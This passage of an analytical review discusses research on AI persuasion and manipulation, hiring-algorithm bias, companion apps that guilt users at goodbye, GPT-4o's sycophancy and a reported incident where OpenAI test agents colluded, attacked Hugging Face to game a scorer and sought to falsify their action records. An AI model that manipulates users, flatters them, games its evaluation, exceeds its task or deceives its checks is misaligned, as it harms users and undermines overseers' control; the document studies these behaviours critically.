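- The control group turned over cards containing arguments for one side.

Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up or risk part of their bonus, which was at most a few pounds. The funds, health supplements and campaign groups were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

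Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining way to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. They report the results as odds ratios. In the investment experiments, 327 of the 502 people whom the manipulative version argued against switched to its preferred fund, compared with 153 of 435 in the control group, so the odds ratio is

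(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44

A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
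| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more likely to act on the model's advice about health and policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

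Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, social pressure, and false urgency or scarcity, as in "only two left". At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal. Yet no policy outcome differed significantly between the two. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict their success.

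The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the tactics are useless. The model instructed to manipulate did at least as well on all twelve outcomes in the table, and significantly better on three, all about investment or health. The researchers did not count tactics in the investment and health conversations because they had checked the counting method only on policy conversations. The method was also unreliable in borderline cases, agreeing with human judges only 57% of the time.

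Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the media were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt with people who were already resisting it.

The model given only a goal was also a flawed comparison, because both versions hid their goals and the researchers themselves say that rational persuasion relies on transparent ones. A chatbot that secretly promotes one fund by listing its advantages may use none of the eight tactics and still manipulate people. An experiment could test this by adding a version that says at the start which fund it has to promote.

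### Persuasion by volume

The investors may have changed their minds partly because the model taught them something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied this more respectable kind of persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They instructed several leading models to change people's views by giving them information. Nearly 7,000 people took part in text conversations, mostly about British policies, without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI.

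The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching, in which the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap only slightly.

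The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People could barely tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the feeling that the partner had lied (r = 0.05).

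An informative style therefore doesn't guarantee a fair process. A model that produces as many relevant claims as it can, some of them wrong, may mislead people more effectively than one that tries to make them feel guilty, even if it doesn't aim to mislead anyone. Its listeners can't be relied on to complain, because false claims gave them as strong a feeling of having learned something as true claims did.

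In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence, again compared with a neutral chat. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. Among people who answered a follow-up survey on policy, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

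*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But in all these studies, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation, which may never occur when people use a chatbot for something like planning dinner.

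### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to study persuasion in more ordinary use. After 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, the researchers secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some of them. For the next eight weeks, it argued against those users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other users kept the normal chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

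The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers devised that comparison after the experiment, and the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in each conversation, compared with 212 in the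 open conversation.

Timing probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks before they were measured. Among those who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though this comparison was also made after the fact. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a conversation's effect fades within months, so the lasting difference could be much smaller than tenfold.

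The experiment does not show that hidden instructions are harmless. In a separate test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to present the subject favourably. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A company could get a similar result without paying anyone if it chose a subject its users already ask about, such as which phone to buy.

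The covert campaign had very little effect, but judged by process, it still wronged everyone it tried to influence without their knowledge, including those who ignored it, unless agreeing to join a study that might involve persuasion counts as consent. Members of the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues think this would discourage companies from trying the same thing.

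### What a measured effect leaves out

A change of mind doesn't show whether the argument that produced it was sound. In the open conversations about basic income, the chatbot argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents, and both groups moved towards the position it argued. If the evidence favours basic income, the supporters moved away from the evidence and the opponents towards it, but both shifts count as successful persuasion in the average. Such experiments measure a model's power to influence people, which good teachers also have. The measurement is still useful for any system that might misuse that power.

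Measures of outcomes also miss failed attempts. If a shop's chatbot lies to a thousand customers and none believe it, the lies have no effect on their beliefs, though most people would want the shop to know about them. Counting tactics catches some failed attempts, but only those that use a listed tactic. The models that Wen and colleagues trained often misled their judges with invented evidence, which is not among the eight tactics that Google DeepMind counted.

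Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot behaves like the simulated therapist, pushing 2% of its users 30 points towards a harmful choice and leaving the rest alone. The average shift is

0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points

and few experiments are large enough to detect that. Researchers could look at susceptible users separately, but they would have to know in advance what makes someone susceptible, which the model may have learned and they have not.

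Experiments cannot test the most serious harms, because no ethics committee would let researchers find out whether a chatbot can talk people into hurting themselves. Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and small bonuses for this reason, so the harm shown in even their clearest results falls far short of the significant harm that the EU's ban on manipulation requires. They suggest that small individual harms may still add up across a society. That is plausible, but people who risk a £1 bonus on a chatbot's advice may not risk their savings on it.

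### Running Tarsney's test

Tarsney's standard would separate good arguments from misleading ones, because it compares people's views with those they would endorse after a proper investigation. Suppose researchers want to test a chatbot that sells extended warranties for washing machines:

1. Each participant estimates the chance that the warranty will pay for itself, and says whether they would buy it.
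2. The researchers randomly assign participants to the sales chatbot, a chatbot told only to be helpful, or a conversation about something else, and repeat the questions.
3. Over the next week, they give everyone the contract, repair statistics, independent reviews and anything else they ask for, and pay them for several hours of reading and thinking.
4. Participants say what estimate they would now endorse, and which choice would have been right for them.

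The warranty has to be real because an invented product has no public record for participants to investigate. The table shows how three people might respond to the sales chatbot.

| | Before | After the chatbot | After investigating | Shift | Change in distance from informed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 50% | 60% | 30% | +10 | +10 |
| Ben | 20% | 35% | 40% | +15 | −15 |
| Chloe | 60% | 90% | 70% | +30 | +10 |

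An ordinary persuasion study would report an average shift of 18 points in favour of the warranty. On Tarsney's standard, the chatbot misled Asha, helped Ben and oversold a reasonable idea to Chloe. The average distance from their informed views changes by less than 2 points, so the researchers should also report how many people ended up further from those views.

Researchers would have to account for random changes of mind. If someone's first estimate already matches their informed view, any change, even a random one, moves them away from it and would look like deception. Researchers can measure this effect in the group that talked about something else and subtract it. The sales pitch might also bias the investigation, if people look for reasons to defend what they have just said. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups should reach similar informed views on average.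 A clear difference would suggest that the chatbot had influenced the informed views used as the benchmark.

The experiment would take 2,400 hours to test one chatbot on one product, with 300 participants each investigating for eight hours. Tarsney suggests that evaluators worried about misuse could focus on prompts that encourage a model to deceive, or that ask it to persuade without discouraging deception. Only the version of Gemini 3 Pro with instructions to manipulate came close to this, because the other had instructions not to deceive. Researchers could add an investigation stage to a similar study if they replaced the invented products with real ones.

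The investigation would also undo much of the harm, since participants would learn the facts before they paid for anything. This makes the experiment easier to justify than one that leaves people misled for longer, but it limits the test to decisions that can wait a week. The experiment could not show what happens when a chatbot urges a distressed user to do something that same night.

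## Observations of deployed systems and incidents

Researchers can study systems already in use for harms that no ethics committee would let them cause in an experiment. For example, at least one American hospital gave Black patients less help than equally sick white patients without noticing. Researchers have less control over what varies in these studies than in experiments, and they often depend on a company for the records.

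### A health algorithm that predicted costs

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They analysed the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk score was above a threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

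The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they would need, and did not use race. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

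Nothing in the study suggests that the developer chose to predict cost in order to exclude Black patients. When the researchers reported the problem, the developer confirmed it in its own data and worked with them on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the disparity by 84%. The researchers could find the problem because they had patients' medical records as well as their scores; they would not have found it by changing a patient's race and running the algorithm again.

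### Identical applicants with different names

Audits of hiring systems usually change the applicant's apparent race or sex and keep the qualifications the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite invented applicants for real job adverts to a phone interview. The study used 24,024 pairs of applicants, and the two applicants in each pair differed only in name.

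GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. A test for differences by sex, with 48,048 pairs per model, gave similar results.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
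| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 0.18 towards women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 towards Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation. They suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the bias in their source texts, sometimes too far. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and even if true, it would not show that any developer wanted to favour Black applicants.

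Other audits have found different results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

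The two audits tested different decisions, and a model could favour women for interviews while expecting them to earn less. Keita and colleagues also changed more than the name. One résumé belonged either to Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", or to Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". In a test on 300 résumés, they gave both sexes the same descriptions, and a man's name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate in only four of eight combinations. The masculine descriptions raised it in all eight. Much of the gap therefore came from wording that an employer might see as a real difference between candidates, even though the researchers had assigned it by sex.

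Keita and colleagues also list earlier audits with conflicting results. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove those gaps. An employer therefore can't rely on general claims about which groups language models favour, and has to test the model, prompt and decision it uses.

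### Treatment and selection rates

An audit with matched applications tests treatment, because it shows whether the same person would have got a different answer with a different name. The House of Lords applied a similar test in James v Eastleigh Borough Council, a case about swimming pool admission, so under British law a clear gap in results between names would be good evidence of direct discrimination, whatever anyone's motive. In an American disparate treatment claim, an employer who did not know that the model responded to names could argue that race was not one of the reasons for the decision.

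Such an audit can't test for disparate impact, which depends on how a practice affects the people who actually apply. The hiring model that used postcodes would pass the audit because names and race weren't among its inputs, yet it selected group B at two-thirds of group A's rate. Conversely, a model that invited 53% of Black applicants and 50% of otherwise identical white ones would be treating them differently, but the ratio of 0.94 would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

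In one of the 34 comparisons in *AgentFairBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet selected 50.0% of profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a selection-rate ratio of 0.77. Researchers shouldn't present a ratio calculated from invented applicants as a measure of impact. This test used 24 profiles that the researchers had picked deliberately, and *AgentFairBench* describes the ratio as a screening statistic, not a finding about any deployed system.

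Real selection rates require an employer's or vendor's records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses data from pymetrics, which supplied hiring assessments to many employers. Its algorithms selected 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is

0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90

so the overall figures pass the four-fifths test. The study argues that each position needs its own test, because an average can hide a problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The first employer selects 40 Black and 60 white applicants, and the second selects 60 Black and 50 white applicants. The combined ratio is 0.91, although the first employer's is 0.67.

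Selection rates don't show why a group did worse. If Black applicants had less relevant experience for a particular job, a fair assessment might produce the same gap as a biased one. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how well people did the job, and employers don't have that information for the applicants they rejected.

### Companions that object to goodbyes

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell from a prepared list, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used any of six tactics, such as making the user feel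 guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

One app, Flourish, never used them. Across the other five, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) did. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The paper's abstract calls the farewell messages "real farewells", but no customer wrote them. The 37.4% figure applies only to replies to farewells, not to all conversations. In three sets of real chats, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations.

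De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied politely, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. When it described grabbing them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

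Curiosity and anger explained the extra time better than enjoyment did, so the tactics probably weren't just making the conversation more pleasant. The effect was small, an extra minute or so, and some people may have spent that time complaining. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, which suggests that a company using them could lose customers.

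Nobody has shown that the companies intended any of this. De Freitas and colleagues infer a likely purpose from how the apps make money, and note that Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, behaved differently. That comparison is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Character.ai offers millions of characters written by its users, and a character described as a jealous boyfriend may object to goodbyes because jealous boyfriends in fiction do. Under the function-based definition, the replies would be manipulative if they persisted because they kept people talking. The companies' training data and tests of alternative replies could show whether that is why they persisted, but the researchers had only the replies.

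### The model OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained how the behavior had arisen and acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI said it had not intended this. It said the update gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other training that kept flattery in check. The danger of training on approval, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated with simulated users, affected real users in this case.

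Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. None of the tests it used to approve a release specifically measured flattery. These facts suggest carelessness more than a plan to manipulate people. However, they come almost entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check how much each change to the training contributed.

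### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder initially reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. A month later, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research reached a different conclusion.

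Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

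The evidence comes from the agents' messages and from about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of the agents as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in finding solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

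These figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Written reasoning can also misrepresent what produced an agent's behaviour, as the experiments on hints showed.

The agents' conduct gives the conclusion some independent support. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. They kept looking for ways to cheat because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. By Ward and colleagues' test for intention, getting the answers can't have been their only reason for attacking, since they already had them. The test isn't conclusive here, because a solution that looked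 legitimate would still have been useful to them.

Whether the agents deceived anyone depends on the definition. At least 20% were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, and in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. But the check they were trying to evade did not exist, so on the traditional definition this was at most attempted deception, and only if the scorer could have beliefs. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents aimed to deceive people. One of the clearest was an agent's harmless-sounding description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's files.

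No researcher designed this episode to tempt the agents, so it is better evidence than Anthropic's constructed story about Kyle that such behaviour can arise in a company's ordinary work. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the incident had no control group, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the agents would have attacked if their tasks had been possible, or if they had not found each other.

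### California's case

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives little weight to the agents' intent. It dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It refers to the incident as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

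The complaint relies on California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing such models without adequate safeguards, which alleges knowledge of a danger but not an intention to attack anyone. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

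The court has not ruled on these allegations. If it accepts the state's approach, it could hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether an agent can have a motive. Evidence about the agents' aims could still help the state. If a developer knows that its models look for ways to cheat when they can't complete a task, it is easier to argue that the developer should have expected them to do so here.

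### Cases that nobody reports

Publicly known incidents are not a representative sample. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was obvious and affected nearly everyone. If the model had flattered only a few dependent users, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did, it might have stayed in use for months. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A less observant victim might never have noticed the attack or reported it.

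The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. We can't calculate a rate from this figure without knowing how many tests the company ran and what it counted as losing control. The Attorney General says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

Wijk and colleagues had far better access, including free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, but on terms the company had agreed to. They spent six days at its offices, OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response to the incident and how training had produced the behaviour. They stand by their findings, but say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of what they wrote and redacted.

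METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. With the same kind of access to companion app companies, researchers could find out whether a company had noticed that guilt kept its users talking, and how it responded.

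## How people judge machines that do harm

People are more likely to report a harmful system if it makes them angry, and their anger often depends on what they think the wrongdoer wanted. They might mistakenly excuse a machine because it bears nobody ill will, which is an intuitive form of the no-motive argument. They might also mistakenly attribute ill will to a machine because it writes so much like a person.

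### The receptionist who lies

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked 333 people in the United States about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so when a guest asks for her, he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot driven by AI. In one ending the manager was in her office, and in the other she had just gone out, which made Ken's statement accidentally true.

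When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, both when Ken was a human and when Ken was a robot. When it was true, 75% called the human's statement a lie and 64% called the robot's a lie, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four versions, roughly three-quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

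When Ken's statement turned out to be true, most people still said he had lied, but fewer than 20% thought he had actually deceived the guest. This fits the traditional view that deceiving has to succeed but lying does not. When the statement was false, the share of people who said Ken lied was about 10 percentage points higher than the share who said he intended to deceive, so a minority may not think lying requires an intention to deceive.

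These answers are weaker evidence about real chatbots than they seem. The story describes what Ken "knows" and "thinks" and gives him an obvious reason to mislead the guest, so anyone who accepts the story has already attributed beliefs to the robot. People are also selective about which mental states they attribute to machines. Kneer mentions research in which participants accepted that a machine had made art but would not say it had wanted to make a painting.

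### Less outrage at an algorithm

People judge machines more leniently than humans when the story doesn't specify the motive. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports eight experiments by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues. In most of them, participants read about a company that hires almost no women because the first stage of its screening gives them low ratings. Some read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did.

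The table gives average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three rows come from an experiment with 770 people, and the last from one with 225 men. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Statement | Human | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener is prejudiced | 74.7 | 59.4 | 0.58 |
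| The screener intended not to hire women | 74.8 | 54.1 | 0.69 |
| I am outraged by the discrimination | 73.4 | 61.1 | 0.42 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 | 0.61 |

Once the researchers took perceived prejudice into account, outrage did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic screeners. Because this result was only a correlation, they also changed perceived prejudice directly. When participants read that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, their outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human screener (5.85). When it came from a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally, the average was 4.96. This is better evidence that perceived motives matter, although some of the anger may have been at the company itself.

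The difference in outrage is modest. It was not statistically significant in the first 240 people, and the researchers then enlarged the sample. It also appeared in five further experiments, which covered race and age as well as sex, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the leniency, since among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference.

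A company can't count on much benefit from this. In another experiment, participants were angrier from the start at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24 points) than at one that used a human screener (11 points). When they learned of the discrimination, their anger rose by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human, and the two companies no longer differed significantly. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm improved the balance between men and women than when a person did.

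Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report the opposite result in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This was a conference poster, which carries less weight than the longer series of experiments, but Bigman worked on both. People's leniency toward algorithms may therefore depend on details of the case that nobody has yet identified.

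### An AI that hacks bank accounts

A screening algorithm only gives scores, whereas newer systems can choose how to pursue a goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user tells it to do this, and in another the user only asks it to make money and the AI chooses hacking by itself. They also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants rated how much the human and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

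| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed it more than the user. But they blamed a human about 20 points more than the AI for making the same choice, and about 40 points more for following the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. If so, people can be lenient towards a machine for reasons unrelated to ill will.

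A further experiment included the company that developed the AI, which had skipped its security tests or ignored their results. Including the company lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Results from earlier studies are mixed on whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans. In some, participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers, while in another they blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same farming decision.

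### What ChatGPT's users think

For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had received answers from ChatGPT that they considered deceptive. The most common kinds were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (47%), while 16% reported invented stories. The researchers use "banal deception" to mean false impressions that arise from how people use and perceive a technology, without any motive in the system. This is close to an effect-based definition, but the survey can't show that the public shares this definition, because the questionnaire supplied the word "deceptive".

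Half of the respondents held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% blamed users. After receiving such answers, 54% kept using it as before, 39% used it less, and 7% stopped.

The researchers interviewed 12 of these people in early 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, and one of them explained, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Yet 11 of the 12 wanted laws or regulations. The other person thought regulation could wait, and was also the only one described as holding ChatGPT itself responsible. Twelve people are too few to establish a pattern, but the interviews show that someone can believe ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally and still want laws or regulations.

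Whom people blame also varies with the kind of problem. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative designs in chatbots, many participants blamed the company, but when a chatbot concealed how it reached its answers, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. Some participants partly blamed users for trusting a chatbot blindly.

### Where the blame goes in court

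Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how jurors reassign blame when they can't assign any to an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

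Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks in both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three participants gave identical first answers to one case, but their later answers differed.

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
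| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion, while participant C reduced the company's share and put more on the victim and the user. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share than if the company had taken all of the AI's share. In 27%, one of them gained more than a proportional increase would explain. Some of these changes may just be inconsistency between two answers to a similar question.

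They could be expensive for a victim. If the loss is $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share of the fault, participant C's second answer reduces the award from $90,000 to $75,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the whole award from any defendant who deployed or used the AI carelessly. In participant C's case, if the user had no money, the company would then pay the full $75,000 instead of only its own $30,000. The victim would still be $15,000 worse off for taking on more of the fault.

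### Leniency and suspicion

There is reasonably good evidence that people judge algorithms more leniently than humans, at least in stories about hiring. But participants still gave the algorithm fairly high scores for prejudice, so few of them can have thought that a machine is incapable of it. They assumed the algorithm was less prejudiced than a person, and information about the programmers could remove that difference.

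There is much less evidence that fluent writing makes people see ill will in a machine. The robot receptionist study comes closest to showing this, but the story itself gave the robot beliefs and a reason to mislead. In another experiment by Bigman and colleagues, 737 people read about a hiring algorithm described either as a calculating tool or as something that forms tastes and opinions "just like a human being". The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 points, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers think people may also trust and forgive human-like machines more, which would cancel out the effect of seeing more prejudice in them.

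People can blame a machine without seeing ill will in it. Nguyen and colleagues found that how much people faulted the AI was at most weakly correlated with how far they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel (0.12 and 0.11). Some participants thought the AI had merely been careless. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed, who were very familiar with fluent text, denied that ChatGPT meant to deceive them.

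A direct test would keep the falsehood the same and change only the writing. Researchers could show some people a shop chatbot message with the claim "only two left" in warm, chatty prose, and show others the same claim as a bare stock notice. They could ask both groups whether the shop's system lied, what it intended and how much blame it deserves. If fluency leads people to see ill will, participants should judge the chatty version more harshly, even when they know that both claims came from the same out-of-date stock list.

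### Complaints, verdicts and regulation

If people are less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased manager, they may be slower to complain about it. None of these experiments measured complaints, and Bigman and colleagues studied onlookers rather than rejected applicants, who may react differently. Still, a regulator would be unwise to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a hiring system is fair, and could audit the system instead.

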